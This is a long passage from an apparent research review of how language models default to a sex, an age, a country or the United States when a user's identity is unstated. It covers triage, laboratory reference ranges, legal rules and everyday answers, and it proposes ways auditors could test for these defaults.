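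| Model | Pairs with different ratings, sex stated | Pairs with different ratings, blind | Woman rated less urgent, for each time the man was (sex stated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews treated any rate of changed ratings above 5% as more than chance, and all five models exceeded it when sex was stated. But ratings from DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron changed about as often, or more often, when the two versions should have been the same. That comparison is imperfect because removing the age may have made their answers less stable. Even so, the share of changed ratings is poor evidence of a sex effect in those three models.

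The last column is more informative, because chance should raise and lower ratings equally often. When DeepSeek's two ratings differed, the woman had the less urgent one about twice as often as the man. In the blind condition that ratio fell to 1.00. Gemini also gave the woman the less urgent rating more often, Nemotron gave it to the man slightly more often, and the confidence intervals for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral included no difference. So a wrong guess about sex would matter most with DeepSeek, where a man mistaken for a woman would be somewhat more likely to wait.

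Young and Matthews also tested Gemini and DeepSeek on cases that kept the patient's age but left out the name and sex. Comparing those ratings with the ratings for the male and female versions would test which sex, if any, each model assumes by default.

To account for chance, Krieger and colleagues gave GPT-4o each of 50 real heart patients' notes 100 times as a man's and 100 times as a woman's. Accuracy differed significantly for 11 notes. It was lower for the woman in eight of them and for the man in three. The largest gap was for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, which ranked on average about sixth among the possible diagnoses for a man and ninth for a woman. Most of the other gaps were less than one place. For heart disease, a male default could therefore help a woman who doesn't state her sex, at least with GPT-4o.

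A model also needs to recognise when a patient's sex matters so that it can ask about it. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, gave six models 117 published cases and asked whether the patient's sex was relevant to the diagnosis. They told each model to act as a female doctor, a male doctor or a doctor of unspecified sex, which shouldn't affect the answer. GPT-4.1 gave the same judgement in all three roles in more than 90% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 81% and the small Llama 3.1 8B in only 59%. Even GPT-4.1 made logical errors. As a doctor of unspecified sex, it judged the patient's sex necessary in 40% of infectious disease cases but relevant in only 20%.

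### Asking for a normal range

Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025), in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, asked for numbers with a known reference population, which none of the tests described so far did. They sent GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o a total of 726,000 requests for the lower and upper limits of 121 laboratory measurements in a 30-year-old man or woman who was 170 cm tall and weighed 70 kg. They repeated each request 100 times per session, in two sessions a day for five days.

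The prompt always names the sex and age, so the study can't show which sex or age a model assumes by default. It measures how much a model's reference ranges vary when the same question is repeated. Meyer and colleagues report a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 26.5% for lower limits and 15.8% for upper limits. If a model's lower limit for haemoglobin averaged 12.0 g/dL and varied by 26.5%, about a third of its answers would be below 8.8 or above 15.2 g/dL.

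The answers for haemoglobin itself may be better than that, because answers were far more consistent for tests that laboratories have standardised. At the upper limit, GPT-3.5's answers varied more than twice as much as GPT-4's and nearly four times as much as GPT-4o's. The medians come from only 246,842 answers, about a third of the total. Meyer and colleagues had to leave out 75 measurements because the models kept changing the units. Some answers were badly wrong. In one, the model multiplied the range for ciclosporin, a transplant drug, by the patient's weight and gave an upper limit of 14,000 nanograms per millilitre instead of 200.

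Variation this large can keep an audit from detecting a default. WHO's haemoglobin cut-offs for men and non-pregnant women differ by about 8%. At a coefficient of variation of 26.5%, an auditor would need around 100 answers about each sex to detect that difference, and more to tell whether an unlabelled answer is closer to the answers about men or those about women.

These numbers are out of date, since all three models date from 2024 or earlier. A newer study, *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, found that its three models differed widely in how well they interpreted real blood-count reports from one Chinese hospital, but it didn't test which group they assume. Repeating Meyer and colleagues' requests on a current model, with the patient's details removed from half of them, would be an inexpensive way to find out.

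### Children, pregnancy and older age

There is good reason to suspect that AI assumes a patient is an adult, because medical AI in general relies on adult data. *TEDDY* (2026), which presents a model for predicting children's diagnoses, notes that only 17% of the AI devices approved by the US regulator are labeled for use in children. Of 181 public collections of medical images, 3.3% contain only children's images and 14.4% mix children's and adults'.

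*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) has the most direct evidence on children. It tested how well models' answers suit children aged 7 to 11. The answers were least suitable when nothing in the message suggested a child, better when the message contained hints, and best when it stated an age. Hints helped some models much more than others. Factual errors were most common in answers about physical health.

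That test covers who the model assumes the user is, not the figures in its answers. But a model that takes children for adults will probably also use adult ranges when they ask about their own bodies.

Even fairly old models could use an age when given one. In *Assessing large language model performance related to aging in genetic conditions*, Othman, Flaharty and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to describe a child and an adult with each of 282 genetic conditions. For conditions that affect both, clinicians found no significant difference in correctness between the child and adult descriptions. The models did worse when the request made little medical sense. When asked to describe an adult with a disease that few patients survive past the age of ten, one model described a 35-year-old without pointing out the problem.

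Clinical laboratories also apply adult ranges to children. Liu and colleagues, who tested the children in Shenzhen, write that most still do. *Inadequate pediatric reference ranges impede the diagnosis of X-linked hypophosphatemia and hypophosphatasia* describes a test in Austria in which researchers sent laboratories a healthy adult's blood sample and asked them to interpret it as a four-year-old girl's. The sample's phosphate and alkaline phosphatase levels would both have been abnormal in a child. The 22 laboratories that replied measured the sample accurately, but only four gave a phosphate range close to the one recommended for children.

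The same sample would make a good test for a chatbot. An auditor could ask whether an alkaline phosphatase of 65 units per litre and a phosphate of 1.08 millimoles per litre are normal, first without an age and then for a four-year-old girl. If the answer is yes both times, the model has made the same mistake as most of the Austrian laboratories. If the answer is yes only when no age is given, the model uses the adult range by default but can apply the children's range.

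In Wong's test, Gemini sent 90% of 65-year-olds of either sex to the emergency room, but at most a third of 38-year-olds. A 65-year-old who doesn't mention their age could therefore get much less urgent advice if the model assumes someone younger. The study doesn't show whether the model makes that assumption, because every message stated an age. Researchers tend to choose a working-age adult: Meyer and colleagues used 30, Wong used 38 for the patient of unstated sex, and Deb Purkayastha and colleagues used 45. To find the default age, an auditor could send Wong's message without an age and compare the answers with those for 25, 38 and 65.

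Pregnancy is easily left out of studies that swap the patient's sex, because a pregnant patient has no male counterpart. Young and Matthews excluded 4,577 obstetric visits for that reason. None of Wong's patients mentioned pregnancy either. Yet a severe headache with disturbed vision in the second half of pregnancy can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure that needs same-day care. A model that answers as if such a patient were not pregnant and probably had IIH could delay treatment for her and the baby.

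Laboratory values allow a simpler check. An auditor could ask whether a creatinine of 80 µmol/L is normal, first without naming a group, then for a woman, and then for a woman who is 12 weeks pregnant, for whom it is high. The auditor could also mention the pregnancy early in a conversation and ask about the creatinine several messages later, since a patient may not think to mention the pregnancy again.

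## What tests show about country and legal system

The evidence is clearer on country than on sex or age, because two large audits from 2026 left the country out of every question. In languages other than English, models gave the US answer about twice as often as coincidence would explain, though often alongside the correct local answer. When asked in English about public rules, models mostly compared countries or answered in general terms. When they had to give a single answer, they usually chose the United States. When asked in Chinese, they gave China's rules about half the time, regardless of the instruction.

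### US answers to questions in other languages

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) presents LocQA, a test of 44 questions about facts that vary by country, such as the emergency number, the legal drinking age and the start of the fiscal year. None of the questions names a place. Annotators translated them into 12 languages and recorded the correct answers for 49 locales, each a pairing of a language and a country. Spanish has 20 locales, including the United States, while Japanese, Hindi, Hebrew and Italian have one each.

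The translators avoided words that would give the country away. In Hebrew, for example, they used the general word for a parliament instead of "Knesset", the name of Israel's. The researchers then put each question once, in each language, to 32 models and measured how far the answers leaned towards the United States:

US bias = share of answers that include the US answer − share expected by coincidence

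For each question, the expected share is the fraction of the language's countries where the US answer is also correct. The overall bias is the average of the biases for each of the 11 languages other than English.

An invented test with four questions shows why coincidental matches with US answers have to be subtracted. The questions are in Indonesian and cover only Indonesia. The drinking age there is 21, as it is in the United States, but the currency, phone code and emergency number all differ. A model that answers every question correctly still gives the US answer to one in four. Its US bias would be 25% without the subtraction, but is 25% − 25% = 0 with it. A second model makes one mistake, giving 911 as the emergency number, so half of its answers match the US ones and its bias is 50% − 25% = 25%.

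In the real test, 50% of answers included the US answer, compared with an expected 26%, for an average bias of 0.24. Bias scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched answers to countries. Human checkers agreed with it on 92% of 80 sampled judgements, and US bias scores were almost identical when GPT-5-mini was the judge.

That doesn't mean half the answers were wrong. Mor-Lan and colleagues sort them into types:

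| Type | What happens | Example | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The US answer replaces the local one | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gives the date of the US constitution | 6.5% |
| Intrusion | The US answer appears beside the local one | Asked in Korean for "my" phone code, a model lists the codes for Korea, the US and Japan | 17.5% |
| Selection | The language's countries differ, and the model picks an answer that matches the US | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model says 911, which works in Mexico but isn't Spain's number | 8.7% |
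| Framing | The model explains the local answer by contrast with the US | Asked in Spanish how many forms verbs have, a model adds English for comparison | 1.4% |

The remaining 16% or so were coincidences, like the drinking age in Indonesia.

### Whether adding the US answer is an error

Erasure is clearly an error, and selection is an error for any user whose country has a different answer. Intrusion is the largest category and the hardest to judge. The Korean reply in the table opens with a note that the code depends on the user's location and labels each code with its country, so a reader in Seoul and a Korean speaker in Los Angeles can both find the right one. The fair criticism is that the United States is so often the extra example. Giving two codes without labeling them would be a more serious fault.

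*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on English questions that people had asked chatbots. It counted a US-specific answer as a fault only if nothing in the question pointed to the United States and the answer neither made its scope clear nor told the user to check local rules. Between 3% and 21% of answers had this fault, depending on the model and the setting. These rates can't be compared directly with LocQA's 50%, because many of *WildSEEK*'s questions had the same answer everywhere.

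Even with written guidelines, people found the fault hard to recognise. Agreement between the two annotators was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose only to 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements. One printed example suggests why. When asked for the easiest way to make the most money, a model names three American companies, Craigslist, DoorDash and TaskRabbit, but doesn't mention any American rules.

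Web search didn't solve the problem. For factual questions, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of unlabelled US answers from 10.6% to 21.0% and lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 14.2% to 9.1%. Only Gemini's improvement was statistically significant, and the average across all three models rose.

LocQA's formula treats intrusion and erasure alike. The expected share assumes that a model picks one of the language's countries at random and gives that country's answer, so a model that lists several answers will usually exceed it. For example, the United States is one of the 20 Spanish locales, so a correct list covering every country would always include the US answer and would score as heavily biased.

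A model that asks where the user lives can get a lower bias score, because its reply contains no US answer. The judge found none of the recorded answers in 18% of replies, and models with more of these non-answers tended to have lower bias scores. A score near zero can therefore come from good local answers or from a mixture of US answers and non-answers. When Mor-Lan and colleagues left out the non-answers, the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

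Erasure and selection matter most to someone deciding whether a product is safe to use abroad. Together they make up about 15% of answers.

US bias was highest, at 0.30, for questions about the state and country, such as the currency or the emergency number, and lowest, at 0.05, for questions about law. These scores need careful interpretation because there were only three law questions, on jaywalking, paid holiday and pepper spray. The US answer to these was correct by coincidence 54% of the time, which left less room for a bias to appear. The drinking age and parental leave, also legal matters, were in the high-scoring group.

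Mor-Lan and colleagues also repeated the questions with the country named, as in "Locale: Mexico". Among models that were right more than 70% of the time, the more accurate ones gave the US answer in a larger share of their errors. Because they made fewer errors, they did not necessarily give more US answers overall. For example, a model that is wrong 20% of the time and gives the US answer in a quarter of its errors would give five US answers per hundred questions, while one that is wrong 8% of the time and gives the US answer in half of its errors would give four.

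### Countries that share a language

A question in Spanish could come from any of 20 countries in LocQA, so Mor-Lan and colleagues also measured which of them the answers fitted:

regional bias of a country = its share of the matches in a model's answers ÷ its expected share

Here, too, a country's expected share is the share it would get if the model picked a country at random for each question. An answer such as 911 counts as a match for every country where it is correct. A score of 1 means the country gets its expected share, and 1.2 means it gets 20% more.

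Answers in Spanish favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. Answers in French favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and those in English favoured the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia.

Countries with more speakers of the language tended to score higher. The best fit was logarithmic, with scores 0.19 higher for each tenfold increase in speakers. This fit accounts for 41% of the variation between countries. Congo is one of the largest French-speaking countries and still scores low, so something else must matter too. The study didn't test other explanations, such as a country's wealth or how much text its people publish online.

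Equal treatment of countries may not be the right target. Mexico has about twelve times as many people as Honduras, so a model that can give only one answer in Spanish will help far more people by giving Mexico's. The fitted line puts Mexico's score only about 0.2 above Honduras's, a much smaller advantage than its population would justify. This doesn't help a Honduran who gets the wrong emergency number, but they would notice the problem if the answer named Mexico.

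When countries share a language, the language of a question doesn't indicate which country's rules apply. During the 2026 tax season, a Canadian business magazine described accountants correcting AI-generated advice that had applied US tax rules to Canadians.

### Tuned models and their base versions

A base model is trained only to continue text. Developers turn it into a chatbot by instruction tuning, which is further training on following requests. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of several open-weight models. They put three solved examples before each question so that the base models would give the right kind of reply. The examples, such as 2 + 2, had answers that are the same in every country.

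In every model family, the tuned version had a higher US bias than the base version. Larger models also had a higher US bias than smaller ones, both before and after tuning. Regional bias tended to fall with tuning, so the answers were spread more evenly across the countries that share a language.

The tuned models also gave more answers per question, and US bias was strongly correlated with the number of answers (0.95). Part of this correlation comes from the formula, because each extra answer is another chance to mention the United States. The judge also had lists of answers only for the language's own countries and the United States, so the score didn't change if a model replying in Korean added the Japanese phone code.

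The comparison therefore can't distinguish a preference for the United States from a habit of adding foreign examples. Counting the answers of another foreign country, such as Germany, in the same way would distinguish them. Either way, tuning changes the answers users see, and a later section considers why.

### Public rules in English and Chinese

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) looked at questions where a user can lose money or rights if the answer assumes the wrong country. They wrote 60 short prompts about taxes, employment, health care, education and other public matters, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". Each prompt had an English and a Chinese version, and neither named a country.

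Four models from US developers and three from Chinese developers gave 2,520 replies to the prompts under three conditions: with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful, direct and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator who couldn't see which model had written a reply recorded whose rules it described. A second person independently coded 150 of the replies and agreed with the annotator on 83% of them.

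The table combines the results for all seven models. Each row covers 420 replies.

| Instruction | Language | US rules | China's rules | Another country's rules | Several countries | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| None | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Helpful and concise | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
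| Helpful and concise | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| One answer only | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| One answer only | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

With no instruction, 72% of English replies and 48% of Chinese replies compared countries or stayed general. Someone writing in Chinese was about twice as likely to get only China's rules as someone writing in English was to get only US rules.

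Telling the models to give one answer raised the share of English replies that described US rules from 23.6% to 74.5%. The share of Chinese replies that described China's rules hardly changed, going from 51.0% to 53.3%, because opposite shifts in two groups of models nearly cancelled out. It rose from 43% to 59% for the US developers' models and fell from 62% to 46% for the Chinese developers' models. So the US default in English was mostly hidden until the models had to give one answer, whereas the default in Chinese was already visible.

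The language of the prompt mattered more than where the developer was based. The Chinese developers' models chose US rules 81% of the time when they had to give one answer in English, compared with 70% for the US developers' models. All seven models leaned towards the United States in English and towards China in Chinese, but by different amounts. Across the three conditions, GPT-5.4 gave US rules in 25% of its English replies and Gemini 3 Flash in 54%.

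The size of the effect is uncertain because so few models were tested. When instructed to give one answer, the US developers' models gave China's rules 58 percentage points more often in Chinese than in English, but the 95% interval runs from 20 to 85 points.

Because the instruction forces a choice, the 74.5% figure overstates what most users would see. It may be a fair estimate for a voice assistant that speaks a single sentence, or for software that uses a model to fill in one box on a form.

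The coding records which country a reply was about, but not whether the reply made that clear. A reply that opens with "In the United States" and one that just mentions the IRS, the US tax agency, are both coded as using US rules, though only the second is a silent default. Wang and Suresh could find out how common silent defaults are by coding the same replies again for whether they make the country clear.

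A general reply isn't necessarily safe either. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the invented example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. A reply that tenants generally have 30 days to file a claim names no country, statute or court, so it would probably count as general, but a tenant who relied on it could miss the real deadline. A better reply explains that the deadline depends on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and where the tenant files. Refusing to discuss housing law at all also fails, because there is something useful to say.

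The Chinese prompts also contain more clues about the country than the English ones. They use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. One prompt asks about *xingzheng fuyi* (administrative reconsideration), a procedure in mainland Chinese law. Taiwan calls its equivalent *suyuan*. Some of the difference between the Chinese and English answers may therefore come from the script and legal terms. Repeating the test in traditional characters with Taiwanese legal terms would show how much.

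### When language is evidence of place

Most people who write in Japanese live in Japan, so a model that gives Japan's emergency number to a question in Japanese will usually be right. English is much weaker evidence of where a user lives. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of active ChatGPT users write mainly in a language other than English. Anthropic put the US share of worldwide Claude use at 21.6% in 2025. If a chatbot had 21.6% of its users in the United States and half of all its users wrote in English, Americans would make up at most 43% of the people writing in English.

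Many of the others write in English by choice. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) covers 54,841 regular users of Microsoft's free chatbot in 2024. In Asia, Oceania and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English tended to be larger than the share of the population that knew English, especially where models performed poorly in the main local language. Models have improved in many languages since then, so the pattern may be weaker now.

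One person may also use two languages. In a survey of Italian users, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), 95% wrote to chatbots in Italian and 52% also used English, often keeping English for work and Italian for personal matters. If a model infers a user's country from language, an Italian employee could get US overtime rules when asking in English at work and Italian rules when asking in Italian at home.

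Migrants and foreign students have the opposite problem, because they may write in the language of a country whose rules no longer apply to them. A Chinese student in Boston who asks in Chinese how to file a tax return needs US rules. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so people who write to ChatGPT or Claude in Chinese are especially likely to live elsewhere. With no added instruction, the US developers' models described China's rules in 43% of their Chinese replies and US rules in under 1%.

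Language can affect medical advice in the same way. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) used a message describing the same symptoms, headache and blurred vision, as the study of patients' sex described earlier. Gemini 3.5 Flash received the message 30 times in each of six languages, and then another 30 times with a sentence placing the patient in the United States. The table shows how often it recommended the emergency room.

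| Language | No location | United States named |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language. When it translated the Japanese message into English before assessing it, the rate rose from 0% to 37%, so it had evidently understood the Japanese. Placing the patient in Tokyo lowered the English rate from 30% to 7%, and placing them in Mumbai lowered it to 0%. The English answers without a location were closest to those for the United States, and with 30 runs each, the 10-point difference between the two could easily be chance.

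Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and then applies that country's medical habits. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rates still ranged from 40% to 97% across languages when every message placed the patient in the United States. Perhaps a message in Chinese about someone in the United States suggests a visitor or a recent arrival. The study also had no placebo sentence, so part of the rise could come from the extra words alone. It covers only one model and one set of symptoms.

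Language can also have too little effect. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it said orange. When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly said green. They tested seven models, all now old, on questions about names, cities and customs in Turkey, Russia, France and Bangladesh. The models usually scored at least 10 percentage points higher when an English question said where the user lived than when the only clue was the local language.

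Adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish, a city or a currency, removed most of that gap. The models already had much of the local knowledge but needed a clearer sign of when to use it. When a user mentions rent in euros or a flat in Lyon, a model should use that detail, which is better evidence of place than the language of the message.

An auditor can check whether a model infers a user's country from their language by asking the same question in two languages, with and without a stated location. For example, the auditor could ask about the tax deadline in English and in Chinese, first with no location and then with "I live in Boston". If only the Chinese question with no location gets China's deadline, the model infers location from language but uses the stated location when there is one. If the Chinese question that mentions Boston also gets China's deadline, the language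 is overriding the stated location.

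## What tests show about the assumed person in everyday answers

Tests partly support the common criticism that language models treat a white, Western, well-off man as the typical person. Many models cast men in the lead when they write scripts in Hindi or Yoruba, most of the famous examples they name come from rich Western countries, and their answers to opinion surveys lean towards Western values. But models tend to identify correctly which jobs women usually do, and some tests find a lean towards women or towards Japanese and Indian customs.

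Some of the disagreement comes from treating three separate findings as one:

| Finding | Question that names no group | Skewed answer | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed figure | How long is a normal working week? | 40 hours, with no mention that this varies by country | Working-time statistics for several countries |
| Skewed example person | Write a short film about a cook. | A man, nearly every time | The share of cooks who are men |
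| Skewed opinion | How important is religion in life? | The view most common in one group of countries | Survey answers from many countries |

A model can have any one of these skews without the others. None of them shows who the model takes the user to be.

### Correct figures, skewed examples

For *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks in their country, and put the same question to eight models. They also asked the models, without mentioning gender, to write scripts and other media about, for example, a Nigerian person working as a cook, and recorded the main character's sex.

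When asked directly, the five general-purpose models largely agreed with the people surveyed, with an average correlation of 0.81. In the scripts, the same models favoured men. Averaged over the 22 roles, the male share rose from 44% in direct answers to 66% in the generated media. For cooks it rose from 16% to 79%. The percentages are approximate because the researchers had to convert verbal answers into numbers, such as 75% for "most often men".

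Part of the skew in invented patients may arise because models always describe the most likely person. That can't explain this result, because such a model would write about female cooks. Kazemi and colleagues point to film and television, where male characters outnumber female ones by about three to one.

The size of the shift towards men depended heavily on the language of the prompt. English prompts that named a country other than the United States produced only a small shift, which could be chance. The shift was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba, about twice as large in Swahili, and absent in Hausa. Grammar doesn't easily explain this, since Hausa has separate words for "he" and "she" while Yoruba and Swahili use one word for both. Testing only in English would have missed most of the effect in Hindi and Yoruba.

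One of the eight models, UlizaLlama3, leaned towards women rather than men in its scripts. Its makers had trained it further on Swahili conversations, mostly with pregnant women and new mothers. Kazemi and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models put too many women in their stories.

Agreement with the survey doesn't prove that a model's figures are right. The researchers recruited people through Facebook advertisements, so the sample was younger, more urban and more educated than each country's population, and it included only 30 Americans. In India, the survey matched official statistics well for five formal jobs (a correlation of 0.89) but much less well for all twelve occupations (0.42), perhaps because official surveys undercount women in informal work.

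A figure can also come from the wrong year. *ChronoCulture* (2026) had models predict how people answered survey questions, such as how important religion is in most people's lives. When the prompt gave no date, more than half of each model's predictions were closest to one of the older surveys, although the newest survey was the most common single match. Llama 3.3 70B matched the newest survey only slightly more often than chance. This looks more like the lack of a clear assumed date than a preference for the past. An answer about "what people think" may therefore need to state a year as well as a country.

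### Where the examples come from

The examples a model chooses can reveal which population it assumes, even when the examples aren't people. Kumar and Mhatre (2025), in *UnWEIRDing LLM Entity Recommendations*, asked ten models to name three examples of each of 44 kinds of thing, including people, buildings and products. With no further instruction, the average answer was 79.8% WEIRD on their measure. The figure was 92.2% for people and 100% for products. The United States appeared in 348 responses, the United Kingdom in 158 and France in 53.

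The typical answer may be even more skewed, because the scoring formula counts only the least WEIRD of three attempts at each question. But the request favours well-known examples, and a list of famous companies in an English-language encyclopaedia would probably have a similar skew. The result shows which examples a student or writer is likely to get, but it doesn't show that the models assume an American when they give advice about sleep or money.

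In *Presumed Cultural Identity* (2025), Pawar, Arora and colleagues asked models for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions without saying anything about the user. The answers drew on Japanese and Indian culture more than on any other.

This may be consistent with the Western lean in famous examples, because another model judged whether each answer favoured a particular culture, and that model may share the default it was meant to detect. A suggestion to wear a kimono is plainly Japanese, but the judge may not count jeans and a T-shirt as belonging to any culture.

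### Guessing who is asking

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied the assumed user by giving 18 models 212 questions that contain no information about the writer, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" The prompt told each model to work out the writer's sex (male or female), race (white or Black), income (low or high), location (urban or rural) and education (low or high) from two options each.

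GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed about nearly everything. GPT-5 nearly always declined to guess, and Claude Haiku 4.5 often did. Some models were selective, such as Qwen2.5-72B, which guessed the writer's education for more than 95% of questions but seldom guessed race or sex.

The models mostly guessed that the person was male, white, urban, educated and well-off. Almost all their guesses about race and location were the same. They often gave no reason for guessing "male", or called it a neutral assumption, but tended to justify "female" by linking the question to care, empathy or planning. These patterns hardly changed with the temperature setting, so random variation doesn't explain them.

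A guess made on request is weak evidence of what a model assumes in ordinary answers. As in the test of patients' sex, the prompt told the models to pick an option and didn't offer "Unknown". White Americans outnumber Black Americans by more than four to one, and about 80% of Americans live in urban areas, so "white" and "urban" are the best guesses about an American writer. A model might never use either guess when it gives advice about a cruise. Most of the guesses disappeared when the prompt allowed "Unknown", as a later section describes.

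#### Whether the guess affects the answer

Panda and colleagues therefore compared three models' ordinary answers with answers to the same questions written for a man and for a woman. They used software that represents the meaning of a text as numbers to measure how far each ordinary answer was from the other two. If the model silently assumes the sex it guessed, its ordinary answer should be closer to the version for that sex.

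| Model | Guessed sex | Questions | Distance to the version for the guessed sex | Distance to the version for the other sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Male | 157 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Female | 53 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Male | 57 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Female | 82 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Male | 105 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Female | 64 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

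The ordinary answer was closer to the version for the guessed sex in all six rows, but only by 0.01 to 0.03. When asked about mutual funds, for example, GPT-4.1 Mini stressed diversification and professional management in both its ordinary answer and its answer for a man. Its answer for a woman added life goals and financial planning.

This comparison is more useful than the guesses because it examines answers that users might see. When a model guessed that a question came from a woman, its ordinary answer was closer to the version for women. If this result is right, it suggests that the assumed user depends on the topic and is not male by default. Gemini also guessed "female" more often than "male".

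The ordinary answer could be closer to the expected version even if the model assumed nothing about the user. Telling a model that a man is asking about nursing may prompt it to comment on men in nursing, while telling it that a woman is asking may change little. The table also lacks a chance baseline, such as the distance between two ordinary answers to the same question.

The reported distances look more like similarities, where 1 means identical. On the usual cosine scale, a distance of 0.93 would mean that two answers to the same question had almost nothing in common. If the values are similarities, the finding reverses, and the ordinary answers were closer to the versions for the other sex. Someone would need to recalculate the scores from the original answers before relying on this result.

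#### Names as clues

Users often reveal something about themselves by giving a name. Pawar and colleagues added "My name is…" to the system prompt, using 900 first names from 30 countries. With Llama, a Korean or Russian name raised the share of answers that favoured the matching culture by roughly 40 to 50 percentage points. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had little effect or lowered that share.

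A name is a poor guide to a person's habits, because a man with a Korean name may have grown up in Brazil. A name stored in memory may also give the model a strong cultural clue even when the user never mentions their name or background. Pawar and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis in which the user's name was the most common single item in ChatGPT's stored memories. An auditor can measure how a stored name affects answers by repeating the same questions with several names and with memory switched off.

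### Adults, children and spoken questions

The ratings by Malaviya and colleagues suggested that GPT-4o's answers suit young and middle-aged adults best. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) found a similar lean toward adults among eight models that accept speech, though it varied by model. They typed in questions such as "How do muscles grow?" without describing the user, and another model judged whether each answer suited an adult or a child. The share of answers judged to suit adults ranged from 51% to 79% and averaged 66%. Qwen3-Omni, at 51%, showed no clear preference.

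The "adult" model answers in this test are formal and written for experts, while the child versions are friendly, funny and written for beginners. For the question about muscles, the adult version discusses "myofibrillar proteins" and the child version describes a tiny construction crew. Many adults would prefer something in between. The results therefore show a tendency towards formal, technical writing, which may or may not reflect an assumption about age.

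The lean changed when the models heard the questions instead of reading them. In another part of the study, the instructions described the adult and child styles and told the models to match the speaker. When the questions came as text, with no clue to age, an average of 60% of answers suited adults. When adults spoke the same questions, only 37% did. Ambilduke and colleagues suggest that training on speech favours a chatty style, which the judge counts as childlike. A voice assistant therefore needs its own audit, even if the company has already tested the text version.

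In the same study, the models leaned towards women, unlike most of the guesses in *DAIQ*. The models had no information about the user's sex and chose between an answer marked for men and one marked for women. They picked the women's answer 78% of the time for health questions and 59% for product recommendations.

The content of the health answers may explain part of this. When a user asks about taking iron supplements just in case, the men's answer says they usually aren't needed, while the women's answer says low iron is more common and worth checking. A cautious model might prefer the women's answer without assuming the user is a woman. The product options differed less, and four of the eight models chose between them almost evenly.

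### Whether models share the opinions of WEIRD societies

The claim that models answer like people in WEIRD societies comes largely from surveys. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) traces it to two studies from 2023. Santurkar and colleagues found that models' answers on US policy were close to those of younger, liberal Americans with college degrees. Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which draws questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center.

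*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) made the link to WEIRD societies explicit. On tests of thinking style, models most resembled people from those societies, and the resemblance fell for populations further from them (a correlation of −0.70). But the models' answers to psychological questionnaires were unlike those of people across the world, so even this early study doesn't support the simple claim that a model answers just as an American would.

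*Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) examines which part of "WEIRD" matters. It compares GPT-3.5 Instruct's answers to 47 questions with survey data from 64 countries and territories, using the earth mover's distance described earlier. Taken separately, higher scores on each of the five traits predicted a closer match with the model. When the researchers considered all five together, only wealth and being Western still did, and wealth was the stronger predictor. The model also matched East Asia and Russia fairly well. "Rich" may therefore describe the lean better than "Western", although the evidence comes from one old model.

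#### Later tests

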